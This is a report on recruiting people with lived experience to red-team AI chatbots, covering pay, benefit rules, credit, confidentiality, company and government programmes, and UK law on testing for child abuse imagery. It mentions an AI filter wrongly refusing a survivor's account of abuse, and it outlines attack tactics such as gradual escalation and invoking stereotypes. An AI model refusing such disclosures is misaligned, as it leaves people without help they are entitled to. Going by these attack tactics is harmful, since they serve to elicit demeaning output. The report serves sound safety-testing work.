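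## What participants are owed in pay, credit and influence

Red-teaming projects that recruit people with lived experience seldom publish what they pay. Two projects that published their rates paid $14 to $19 an hour, while British funders of health research pay members of the public about twice that for advice. Testers may also reasonably want to be credited for their findings, told what the developer did with them, and free to discuss them.

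### What testers earn

Kim and colleagues paid each participant in the *jibangdae* study $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or $15 to $19 an hour. Prakash and colleagues paid abuse survivors $3.50 to judge five chatbot replies. They describe this as $14 an hour, in line with advice from the recruitment platform Prolific. That rate assumes the survey took 15 minutes, so participants who took longer earned less per hour.

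To find these survivors, the researchers paid 1,133 people 40 cents each to take a screening survey about bad experiences with technology. At those rates, the screening cost about $450 and the judging about $400. The survey included questions about what had happened and who had done it, so some people described abuse by a partner for less than two minutes' pay.

Other projects give no figures. Weidinger and colleagues paid at least the living wage where each participant lived. Kim, Tanase and Mallon do not mention pay for the more than 100 disabled people in the *DisaBench* workshops, but they recruited through an employee network, so some participants may have attended during working hours. OpenAI sought outside experts with varied "lived experiences" for its *Red Teaming Network* (2023) and promised to pay for their time, but did not publish a rate.

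Rates for health research are easier to find. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) expects researchers it funds to pay patients, carers and others who help shape their studies. In December 2025, NIHR raised its rates by 10%, to between £13.80 and £495 depending on the task, according to *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research* from UCLH BRC, a London hospital research centre. Centre for Care's *why we updated our co production payment rates and what it means* (2026) adds that the rates had not changed since 2009, while prices had risen by far more than 10%.

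The table includes hourly rates from three British organisations. Two are NIHR-funded research groups, ARC East of England (*Public Contributor Payment Guide*, 2026) and PIRU (*Payment, Recognition and Reward Policy*, 2026). The third is the Medical Research Council, or MRC (*Guidance on payment for public partners*). The dollar figures assume $1.30 to the pound.

| Payer | Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
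| Prakash and colleagues | Judging chatbot replies | $14 |
| Kim and colleagues | Red teaming, questionnaires and an interview | $15 to $19 |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Red teaming and annotation | Living wage or more, figure not stated |
| OpenAI | Expert red teaming | Not stated |
| Kim, Tanase and Mallon | Workshops and annotation | Not stated |
| ARC East of England | Meetings and preparation | £27.50 ($36) |
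| MRC | Interviews, focus groups and reviewing documents | £27.50 ($36) |
| PIRU | Research involvement | £35 ($46) |

Under a day rate, participants earn less per hour the longer the work takes. The MRC pays £165 for a whole-day meeting, including preparation, which is £27.50 an hour for six hours' work but about £18 an hour for nine.

The gap between the British rates and the $14 to $19 an hour paid in the two studies seems to depend more on what organisers call the people doing the work than on how difficult it is. The University of York's *Payment for public involvement in research rate increase* states that NIHR's rise does not apply to research participants, meaning the people a study observes. The Korean testers were participants in this sense because the researchers measured their distress, but the testers also invented scenarios and judged the results. MRC pays £27.50 an hour for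 tasks as light as reviewing a video. An organiser who wants testers' advice should pay them as advisers, even if researchers are also studying them.

### What specialist pay would add

*STAR* shows how much labour a large exercise needs. Participants spent 1,614 hours red teaming and 1,622 hours annotating, a total of 3,236 hours for 8,360 conversations:

3,236 × 60 ÷ 8,360 ≈ 23 minutes per conversation

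About half of that time went on red teaming and half on annotation. Every extra $10 an hour in pay would add $3.87 to the cost of each conversation, or $32,360 in total. If *STAR*'s participants earned $20 an hour, paying them MRC's $36 would have raised the total from about $65,000 to $116,000, and a specialist fee of $100 an hour would have raised it to about $324,000. Some annotators were medical professionals and fact-checkers, but Weidinger and colleagues do not say whether they earned more than the others.

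A developer would need specialists for only some of the conversations. If 1,000 of them concerned a harm that called for lived experience, they would take about 387 hours, and paying $36 an hour instead of $20 would add roughly $6,200.

These sums leave out the time that careful organisers spend on briefing, breaks and debriefing. The Korean participants spent about 11 minutes red teaming per attempt, close to *STAR*'s figure, but the whole session came to 29 to 37 minutes of paid time per attempt. Some of the extra time went on questionnaires and interviews, which a company could skip. Doubling the pay of all 20 participants would have cost another $760.

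### Time, risk and temptation

Paying everyone the same hourly rate is simple and avoids ranking people's knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues paid by time so that nobody had a reason to rush. But whether a flat rate is fair depends on which hours are paid. ARC East of England pays for two hours of preparation before a two-hour meeting of its inclusion forum. Red teamers usually aren't paid for the time they spend going over painful memories before a session or recovering afterward. A flat rate also doesn't account for what the work involves. Someone who provokes insults about her own disability earns the same as someone who tries to extract a password, though she probably feels worse afterward.

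Kim and colleagues think pay should reflect mental effort, emotional labour and lived expertise. NIHR's *Payment guidance for researchers and professionals* (2021) similarly says pay should match the demands of the activity and be fair compared with what the research team earns. The MRC pays public partners the same as members of its own committees. By that standard, a developer that pays a clinician $100 an hour to review replies needs a reason to pay a former patient $15. The developer must offer the clinician more because the clinician spent years training and could earn the fee elsewhere, but that doesn't show that the patient's findings are worth less.

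If people were paid more for having suffered more, organisers would have to grade abuse, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate. Prakash and colleagues avoided naming the abuse they were interested in when they screened people, and only 12% of respondents qualified. Advertising a bonus for survivors would undo that precaution. A company might also offer extra pay for risk instead of making the work safer, if adding $10 an hour is cheaper than having a counsellor on the call.

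Tying the higher rate to the task avoids most of these problems. Anyone who spends an hour trying to get a model to produce slurs would earn more than someone who spends it checking recipes, regardless of either person's history. Survivors who also write scenarios or revise the harm taxonomy would earn more for that work. The company would still have to reduce the risk before paying people to accept the risk that remains.

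The argument for low pay is that higher pay can be an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people accept a risk against their better judgement. An applicant who badly needs $38 might indeed hide her insomnia from a screening questionnaire or stay in a session that is making her ill. But low pay doesn't reduce the risk, so a task that is too dangerous to offer at $40 an hour is still too dangerous at $15. Low pay also gives people less for taking the risk, and it affects who applies, because people with other options can more easily turn down $15 an hour.

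Organisers can more directly reduce the temptation to carry on or hide symptoms for the money. Paying people in full if they stop early, as in the Korean study, removes the financial reason to continue, but applicants may still hide symptoms to pass screening. If those with symptoms could do a gentler task for the same money, they would lose no pay by answering honestly. Researchers could also test whether higher pay distorts judgement by randomly quoting interested people different rates, then checking whether those offered more understand the risks less well or report fewer symptoms.

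### When payment costs people their benefits

Accepting pay can leave people who receive welfare benefits worse off. British claimants have to tell Jobcentre Plus, the government's employment and benefits office, about any paid or voluntary activity, and some need permission first. NIHR's *Welfare Benefits Jobcentre Letter* (2021) warns that claimants who receive payment without permission can have their benefits reduced or stopped.

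Higher hourly rates make it easier to breach the limits on what benefit claimants can earn. Employment and Support Allowance is a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their ability to work. *Payments expenses and costings guidance*, from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, gives a limit of £195.50 a week for permitted work by people who receive it, as of December 2025. At £27.50 an hour, a claimant would reach the limit after about seven hours, and at £35 after about five and a half. A company looking for disabled testers is likely to meet many people in this position.

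PIRU lets contributors spread their payments out, give part to charity or accept a lower rate. Expenses are simpler, since ARC East of England advises that costs repaid exactly, with receipts, do not count towards means-tested benefits. In its *Participation Payments Policy* (2026), the mental health charity NSUN offers contributors a letter to show Jobcentre Plus, and acknowledges that the procedures "may be an additional barrier to taking part".

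Refusing the money can be risky too, because benefit rules sometimes count payments that claimants turned down as earnings. INVOLVE (2016), then a national advisory group on public involvement, said the rules exempted "service users and carers" from this. A chatbot company should not assume that the exemption covers its testers. It could pay for independent benefits advice before anyone signs up. ARC East of England tells its staff to let people contact the adviser themselves, to avoid mistakes in relaying the question or the answer.

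### The work of explaining a harm

Paying participants fairly doesn't settle whether it was fair to ask them to take part. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain uses the term for cases in which privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. She describes this work as unrecognised, unpaid, emotionally taxing and coerced. Refusing may leave the ignorance in place, while agreeing takes time and energy that marginalised people could have spent on something else. They also have to do more work to prove what they have said if the listener is sceptical.

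Someone who answers an advertisement and receives a decent wage is neither unpaid nor obviously coerced, so a well-run exercise is not exploitation in Berenstain's full sense. But an employee whose manager asks her to test a chatbot's treatment of her disability may find it hard to refuse. Scepticism is also a normal part of red teaming, and testers often have to justify their findings in writing, sometimes to an adjudicator who has never experienced the harm. Organisers should pay for the time this takes.

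Radi, writing about trans groups in Philosophie InDebate, describes a pressure that pay does not relieve and calls it epistemic extortion. Institutions ask these groups to help with projects that will affect their communities and will go ahead whether or not the groups take part. In red teaming, a former patient might believe that a company should not offer an eating-disorder chatbot at all. If the company will launch it next month anyway, she can only choose whether to help make it less dangerous.

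Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees that Berenstain identifies ways of asking that people should avoid, but objects that her account creates further barriers. In red teaming, for example, a company could cite the burden on survivors as a reason never to consult any. A better response to Berenstain is to pay survivors, accept a refusal without argument, and read what they have already published before asking them to explain it again.

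### Approval without power

Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People do unpaid work when a company trains a model on their data without asking. A one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which communities help decide whether and how to build a model.

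By these definitions, a single afternoon spent attacking a finished chatbot is paid work with some consultation, though it may still make the chatbot safer. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how American corporations in the 1970s and 1980s involved office workers in designing technology, which improved the products and saved money but did little to empower the workers. Singh and colleagues raise a similar worry about red teaming, asking whether the public is "a resource being used".

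The company may also gain a reputation for having listened. If it advertises a chatbot as "tested with abuse survivors", readers will probably assume the survivors were satisfied, even if they reported dozens of failures and the company fixed only two. Testers could guard against this if they had the right to see such claims before publication and add a statement of disagreement.

Bounties let more people test AI systems but usually leave the company in charge. A bug bounty rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and a bias bounty rewards them for reporting biased output. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI's original security bounty offered $200 to $20,000 per finding. People who found no flaws would have earned nothing, and someone who spent 20 hours finding one minor flaw, at $200, would have earned $10 an hour.

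In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for reporting safety risks and abuse of its products. The examples in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* include hijacked AI agents, leaked company information and threats to accounts. None of these obviously covers a reply that demeans disabled people or gives an abuse survivor bad advice.

For *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), Dennler and colleagues held a workshop in which queer participants criticised and redesigned bias bounties. The tasks included extending an existing harm taxonomy to people with several marginalised identities, listing the harms a particular system could do to queer people, and rethinking the bounty format. Participants questioned who owns bounties, what they reward and whether they work, and the researchers concluded that communities should own them. The researchers acknowledge that the workshop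 probably missed people who do not want to be seen near LGBTQ spaces.

The objection to bounty incentives is especially strong when testers are targets of the harm, because they earn the bounty only if the system insults them. A community that ran its own bounty could pay for careful attempts whether or not they succeed, and choose which systems and harms to examine. It would still need funding, and the developer would still decide what to fix.

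### Forms of influence

Contributors to *DisaBench* could veto a proposed harm category but could not require one to be included. Kim, Tanase and Mallon acknowledge that working for an AI developer may have given them a motive, conscious or not, to frame harms in ways the company could easily address. Letting contributors add categories would counter that motive better than letting them remove categories. A veto over a product's release would suit only people with a mandate to speak for others, such as a panel elected by the benefit claimants a government chatbot will advise.

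A reply to each finding is a smaller demand, and developers have less excuse to refuse it. The developer would tell the tester whether it accepted the finding, what it changed and, if it changed nothing, why. The tester could then try the same conversation again. At ten minutes per reply, answering the 52 successful attacks in the Korean study would take less than nine hours. If a third of *STAR*'s conversations contained a failure, individual replies would take about 460 hours, a seventh of the time participants spent on the exercise. Grouping similar findings would reduce this. Testers who accepted the hurt for the sake of better AI would also learn whether their work led to any changes.

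Credit needs more care, because publicity can harm the person being credited. *DisaBench* has three authors with lived experience, and its acknowledgements name two other people for annotation. The workshop participants appear only as members of the disability community, and nobody can trace a category to any of them. This protects their privacy but hides where the ideas came from. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, points out that many concepts develop within marginalised communities before outsiders take them up, if they ever do. The outsiders may then get the credit.

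Authorship suits people who helped design a study and can answer for its conclusions. Other testers could choose to be credited under their own name, a pseudonym or a collective name, or not at all. They could make this choice shortly before publication, because a survivor who was happy to be named months earlier may by then have reason to fear her former partner.

Transcripts can identify people too, since testers put their own histories into prompts. Weidinger and colleagues told red teamers that "nothing you say will ever be attributed back to you" and that they would use the conversations only for research. Testers could also have a say in whether a developer may train models on their words, share them with other companies or publish them. They should be able to withdraw a transcript until a stated date, because removing its influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting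 the transcript. Dennler and colleagues analysed only the workshop material that participants agreed to share.

Confidentiality terms can make several of these rights useless. OpenAI told applicants to its red teaming network that they would work under a non-disclosure agreement and that projects might remain confidential indefinitely, though it said it had published many earlier findings. Some secrecy is reasonable while a model is unreleased or a dangerous flaw is unfixed, and nobody should publish a working method for getting self-harm instructions. But if confidentiality is indefinite, a company could release a chatbot with a failure that a tester had reported, and she would be unable to warn the people it endangers.

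A fairer agreement would let the company keep dangerous details confidential but set a date after which testers could describe the problem in general terms and say whether they thought the company had fixed it. From the start, testers would be free to discuss their pay, their treatment and their own past, and to tell a therapist anything they needed to.

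## How companies and public bodies have organised participation

Announcements about outside testing often list clinicians, cultural experts, members of the public and people with lived experience together, as if they were interchangeable. In most programmes whose methods are public, the organisers recruited professional experts or ordinary users. Microsoft's disability project is the clearest exception, but nobody outside the company can trace a participant's finding to a change in a product. The law has done little to change this. Several public bodies offer advice on red teaming, and the European Union requires some developers to red team their models, but those developers can comply without recruiting anyone who has suffered the harm.

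### Whom the large AI companies recruit

OpenAI seeks people with varied lived experiences for its red teaming network, but it picks the members for each project and keeps the work confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, anyone who has had an eating disorder has tested ChatGPT's responses about food.

OpenAI has said more about its work on mental health, which relied on clinicians. In October 2025 it announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people who showed signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They wrote model answers, rated replies and advised on what a good reply should do, so they helped define harm as well as judge outputs. OpenAI then updated the model behind ChatGPT and reported that the share of replies falling short of its standards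 had dropped by 65% to 80%. This is an unusually clear link between outside advice and a product, though OpenAI set the standards, made the changes and measured the results itself. The clinicians agreed with each other about replies only 71% to 77% of the time, and former patients might have disputed some of their verdicts too.

Anthropic's plans came closer to involving people with lived experience. In December 2025 it said that the International Association for Suicide Prevention was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm to advise on how Anthropic's model, Claude, should handle conversations about suicide. This gives them a role in defining harm, which can shape every later test, but not in the red teaming itself.

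Companies also have arrangements with crisis services to refer users to help. ThroughLine, a New Zealand firm, maintains a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. According to The Express Tribune, when an AI system detects signs of a possible mental health crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which finds a human-run service nearby. OpenAI confirmed that it works with the firm. Helpline staff and callers may know a lot about how chatbots fail people in a crisis, but a referral service does not involve them in testing models.

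Other companies have recruited by demographic group. When Meta tested its Llama 2 models in 2023, its more than 350 red teamers included specialists in subjects such as civil rights and election fraud, and people from a range of ethnic, gender and income groups. Meta alternated rounds of attack with rounds of retraining. On one model, the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a forbidden reply fell from 1.8 to 0.45, but the figures don't show what each tester contributed to this fall. Like Google DeepMind's *STAR*, the exercise recruited in-group testers without establishing which of them had suffered the harm.

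### Microsoft's disability project

Microsoft's publications show where affected people fit into its testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company divides the work. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, agrees on categories of harm with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Red team staff then attack products, sometimes acting as criminals and sometimes as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. They only identify risks, and the teams that own the products develop the fixes.

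Under this arrangement, employees imitate the people a product might harm. The *DisaBench* project instead involved disabled people in three of the four tasks: defining the harms, eliciting them and judging the results.

The work began with red teamers and disabled contributors trying out several models together, while the five workshops gathered failures from a wider group. Participants came from several parts of the world and between them had all the major types of disability. The red teamers supplied a working framework for finding and repairing failures, and the disabled contributors decided what belonged in it. They added harms that a list of slurs would miss, such as advice to hide a disability, and pity that hurt users even when they already knew not to trust the chatbot. Five more working sessions turned this material into categories.

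Workshop participants also suggested methods of attack, such as starting with a harmless request and making each message worse, or invoking a common stereotype to see whether the model would go along with it. The team's red teamers and disability specialists then wrote prompts covering seven areas of life, including work, healthcare, education and voting. GPT-4o drafted 26 of the 175 prompts by adapting a prompt about one disability to another, and a disability specialist revised each draft. Kim, Tanase and Mallon had people write the rest so that each prompt would reflect how a disabled person might really ask.

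The workshops presumably missed disabled people who were out of work, because participants were recruited through a network of disabled employees. People whose disability keeps them out of work may ask a chatbot different questions, about benefits or about whether to tell an interviewer about their disability. Their absence matters because the benchmark covers work and money, the subjects in which they have the most at stake.

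Timing also limited the project's influence, because the three models the team tested were already in use. Only Phi-4 belongs to Microsoft, and Meta and xAI had no obligation to act on the findings about the other two. The paper lists a taxonomy, a method and a dataset as its contributions, but no repaired model.

The disabled participants' knowledge could still inform tests of later products that they don't attend, because Microsoft plans to build the prompts into an open-source red-teaming tool that other developers can use without extra equipment. The company's red team completed more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, or over 20 a year, and could hardly have held five workshops before each one.

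But reuse also fixes those ideas at one point in time. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish benchmarks, which measure harms people have already defined, from red teaming, which can explore unfamiliar ones. By that distinction, *DisaBench* began as red teaming and ended as a benchmark. Kim, Tanase and Mallon call it a repeatable framework rather than a static dataset, which is fair if later teams repeat the workshops. Running the old prompts will be much cheaper, but a developer that does only that will learn nothing about harms disabled people have noticed since.

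### Findings that arrive too late

Whether anyone acts on a finding depends partly on when it arrives. Of the 17 practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and 4 described tests just before release. By then, a finding that casts doubt on the basic design may delay the launch.

Managers did not always welcome such findings. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should deliberately lose to the "blue team", the colleagues defending the system. Another tester's team made a weather prediction system produce fake disaster reports. His managers liked the reports at first and thought they might attract attention on social media. Then the team got into the back end and paused the sensors, exposing a flaw that the defenders could not repair. The managers were furious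 and ordered the attacks to stop.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. If employees with technical evidence struggle to get a serious flaw fixed, an abuse survivor recruited for an afternoon is unlikely to do better unless someone senior has agreed in advance to respond to her findings.

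Few of these practitioners drew on research with users. One company recruited what it called "high-quality users", but it wanted aggressive people who could imitate attackers. Other testers tried to imagine the user's point of view. When the interviewers asked these testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to "only consumers".

A company that consults only professional experts can miss problems that testing with users would reveal, as happened with a therapy chatbot. Psychologists advised on its design, and an engineer said there was nothing wrong with their questionnaires. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot gave them the questionnaires, and long ones made some users anxious or resistant, so the company shortened them. The psychologists had not foreseen the need for this change because they knew the questionnaires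 better than they knew chatbots. When some users showed signs of distress during testing, the company arranged for them to see counsellors. The engineer regarded this as a duty to people helping with the test.

Some organisations decided which harms to test for before testers arrived. A risk management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion, and had to find prompts that made the chatbot use them. A reply that humiliated a disabled user in polite language would have passed this test. An engineer at an online retailer said regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it would aim to be "the second least" compliant on safety.

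These accounts come from one country, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through other interviewees. More than half had been red teaming for under a year. The lists of forbidden words reflect Chinese regulation, and a large American laboratory may well treat its testers better. The timing problem is more general, though, because changing a plan is cheaper for any company than changing a finished product. People with lived experience can influence the design if they help write the harm taxonomy at the start, but if they are brought in to attack the finished chatbot, they can mostly influence its filters.

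*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators first ask the people concerned where and how a system will be used. Red teamers would then look for failures in those settings, and field tests would measure how often the failures occur in regular use. The paper cites a workbook from Britain's Alan Turing Institute that begins by asking which groups the system is most likely to harm. The paper also notes that many organisations lack the skills to turn user reviews and complaints into product changes. A company without those skills could recruit excellent testers and still fail to act on their findings.

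### The Christchurch Call benchmark

Elevate, a new benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, tests whether chatbots encourage people who are drifting towards violent extremism. It is one of the most recent public projects, and it gives victims no defined role, although it grew out of a terrorist attack. In 2019 a terrorist murdered 51 Muslim worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. The governments of New Zealand and France then launched the Christchurch Call, a set of 25 commitments by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content from the internet. The foundation supports that work.

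Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe a three-stage test of chatbots. Researchers wrote scenarios based on publicly available intelligence about extremism. Software then simulated a vulnerable user in a conversation with each chatbot, and human and AI judges scored the results. A panel of researchers and practitioners, including some practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent movements, checked whether the scenarios were realistic.

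In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, who advises the foundation, after the team had tested 11 chatbots. In some scenarios, a user looked for information, and the team tested whether the chatbot detected a reason to refuse or to hold back part of an answer. In others, a user had a grievance, and the team tested whether the chatbot made the user's views more extreme. The foundation based its criteria on the three areas of greatest agreement at its earlier workshops with governments, civil society groups, researchers and technology platforms.

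Former extremists could have brought lived experience to this work, as could survivors of attacks and bereaved relatives. Former extremists know what it is like to be drawn in, and might recognise a reply that would have pushed them further. Survivors and bereaved relatives know what the violence does, and many have also faced the hatred that precedes it. Former extremists have more relevant experience for the grievance conversations, because the benchmark tests how a chatbot affects its user. Survivors have a stronger claim to help decide how much risk is tolerable. People from either group may have attended the workshops as members of civil society organisations, but the published descriptions name neither as a group the foundation recruited.

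The practitioners are a reasonable substitute for former extremists for some purposes. They have heard many people explain how they came to join a movement, and using them avoids asking former extremists to read propaganda again, which could be risky. But, like the clinicians who judged simulated teenagers, they mostly know how people talk to a professional, not to a chatbot. A few former extremists could read the scenarios and correct the wording without taking part in any conversations.

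Under the scoring method, a chatbot failed a conversation only if most of the judges said it had. Rice defended this on the grounds that people disagree about where venting ends and danger begins, and a rule requiring unanimity would have produced even fewer failures. But the chatbot passes if only one judge, a former extremist, recognises a line that recruiters use. The foundation could keep its majority rule and also publish the conversations to which a minority of judges objected, with their reasons.

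Elevate tests chatbots that are already available. It is too early to expect much evidence that these chatbots have changed, because Jankowicz's interview appeared only in November 2026. The foundation planned to publish its results with recommendations for AI companies and policymakers, but it has no power to make anyone follow them.

### Duties, advice and one-off events

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This duty concerns systemic risks, meaning those that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. The article does not mention affected people as testers, so a company could comply by using only security specialists. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's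 requirements.

In its 2024 profile on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes red teaming by experts, by the general public and by a mixture of the two. NIST writes that members of the public "bring their own lived experiences and perspectives" to the task. This phrase covers anything an ordinary user has lived through. A developer that invited 500 random users to attack a chatbot could fairly claim to have followed this advice, even if none of them had suffered the harm the developer was worried about.

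In 2024 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, published a discussion paper on red teaming generative AI, which sets out good practice but creates no new obligations. In 2025 UNESCO published a playbook for organisations that want to run their own red teaming exercises on gender-based violence. A women's charity could use it to test a chatbot without an invitation from the developer. The charity would decide who takes part and what counts as harm, but it would have no more power to get failures fixed than Sharon Maxwell had with Tessa.

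Governments have also supported public events. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in regional languages. The participants who met in Singapore included specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. They needed cultural knowledge, since a tester who doesn't speak Tamil cannot judge a stereotype expressed in it. But a linguist can know a stereotype well without having been its target. Organisers of a similar event who also wanted lived experience would need to ask about it, as Kim, Lim and colleagues did when they recruited *jibangdae* graduates.

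After an event of this kind ends, participants have no right to know what the developers did with their results, and the models they tested may soon be out of date. A regulator could give such events more influence by requiring developers to publish a response to each type of failure.

### Legal limits on testing for child sexual abuse material

Ordinary red teaming methods may be criminal when the harm being tested for is child sexual abuse. In the UK it is illegal to create, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including images made with AI. A tester who made a model produce such an image, saved it and passed it to an annotator could commit an offence at each step. It is a separate offence to possess any item, including text, that contains advice on sexually abusing children, so a saved transcript in which a chatbot gave such advice might also be illegal.

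In 2025, Lord Hanson was the Home Office minister steering a bill on crime and policing through the House of Lords. He wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies that wanted to test whether a model could produce abuse images were "legally blocked, or face[d] significant legal risk". They therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or confirm that a repair had worked.

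The government had already proposed a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. Hanson's amendments extended that power to other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. Ministers could make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to specified offences committed during a test.

The amendments gave ministers a power to authorise testers at a later date, though press reports made the change sound more immediate. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the government "has approved" child safety charities and technology firms to test AI systems as "authorised testers". The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. A government factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing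 Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the final version includes the testing defence as a delegated power, so ministers still have to use that power before anyone can rely on the defence. A charity that started testing straight away would have taken a serious legal risk.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating child abuse images, with a prison sentence of up to five years. The section did not take effect when the bill became law, or on 29 June when other provisions did. According to the factsheet, it is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers. But a charity studying an adapted model would possess an illegal program, so the testing power allows ministers to permit that too.

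Section 72 has its own defences, which cover acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, work by the intelligence agencies, and work by Ofcom or people who assist it with online safety. A red teamer might argue that her work prevents crime, but she would have to prove it after being charged, and no organiser should ask a volunteer to depend on that. The provision for people who assist Ofcom is more promising because it would allow the regulator to draw on outside knowledge, but it does not specify whom a private company may recruit.

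Similar offences protect adults. Since 29 June 2026 it has been illegal to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on someone who had not consented, so they have a strong reason to test their safeguards. A woman whose former partner made such images of her might offer a photograph of herself for a test. Even if her consent made this lawful, the test would repeat what was done to her, and staff could learn just as much from a picture of an invented person.

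### What survivors of child abuse can still do

The regulations will have to specify whether an authorised charity's permission covers people it recruits for a single project. Even if it does, there is little reason to have survivors generate abuse images. Most adults can recognise such an image, so survivors' knowledge would add little to detecting failures, while exposure to the images could harm them severely. Trained staff at an authorised organisation should do this work.

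Survivors could contribute more to tests of how a chatbot handles conversations. They can describe how an abuser won their trust, what he told them to keep secret and which remark from another adult might have made them speak up. Staff could use this to write a harm taxonomy and scenarios that don't include requests for illegal material. In one scenario, a child mentions that a coach has asked for a photograph and wants to know whether that is normal. In another, an adult tells a chatbot for the first time about abuse that happened decades ago.

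The second scenario tests for a failure that safety measures may cause. A filter that looks for sexual content involving children may mistake a survivor's account for a request for such content, and the chatbot may then refuse to continue and warn her that she has broken the rules. Because that reply contains nothing illegal, a generic red teamer checking for abuse material would mark it as a success. Survivors could say how it would feel to receive it and help write a better one.

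Organisers should still have a lawyer approve the scenarios and the rules for keeping transcripts before these tests start, because a chatbot can produce something illegal in answer to an innocent message. Authorised staff could run each scenario and remove any dangerous text before a survivor reads the reply. If participants live in different countries, the organisers will need legal advice for each country, since a defence under British law does not protect people from prosecution elsewhere.

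Survivors also have a claim to influence how images are tested, even if they never see one. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found 13 the year before. On one web page, the charity found links to models adapted to depict 128 named victims. Testing such a model could create another image of those people's abuse.

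Survivors might or might not accept that as a way to prevent worse harm. Ministers could ask them, before authorising any testers, whether testers may use models built to depict real victims, how long testers may keep the output, and whether to tell a victim that a test has reproduced her likeness. Some victims would want to know and others would find the news unbearable, so the regulations could let each person choose in advance.
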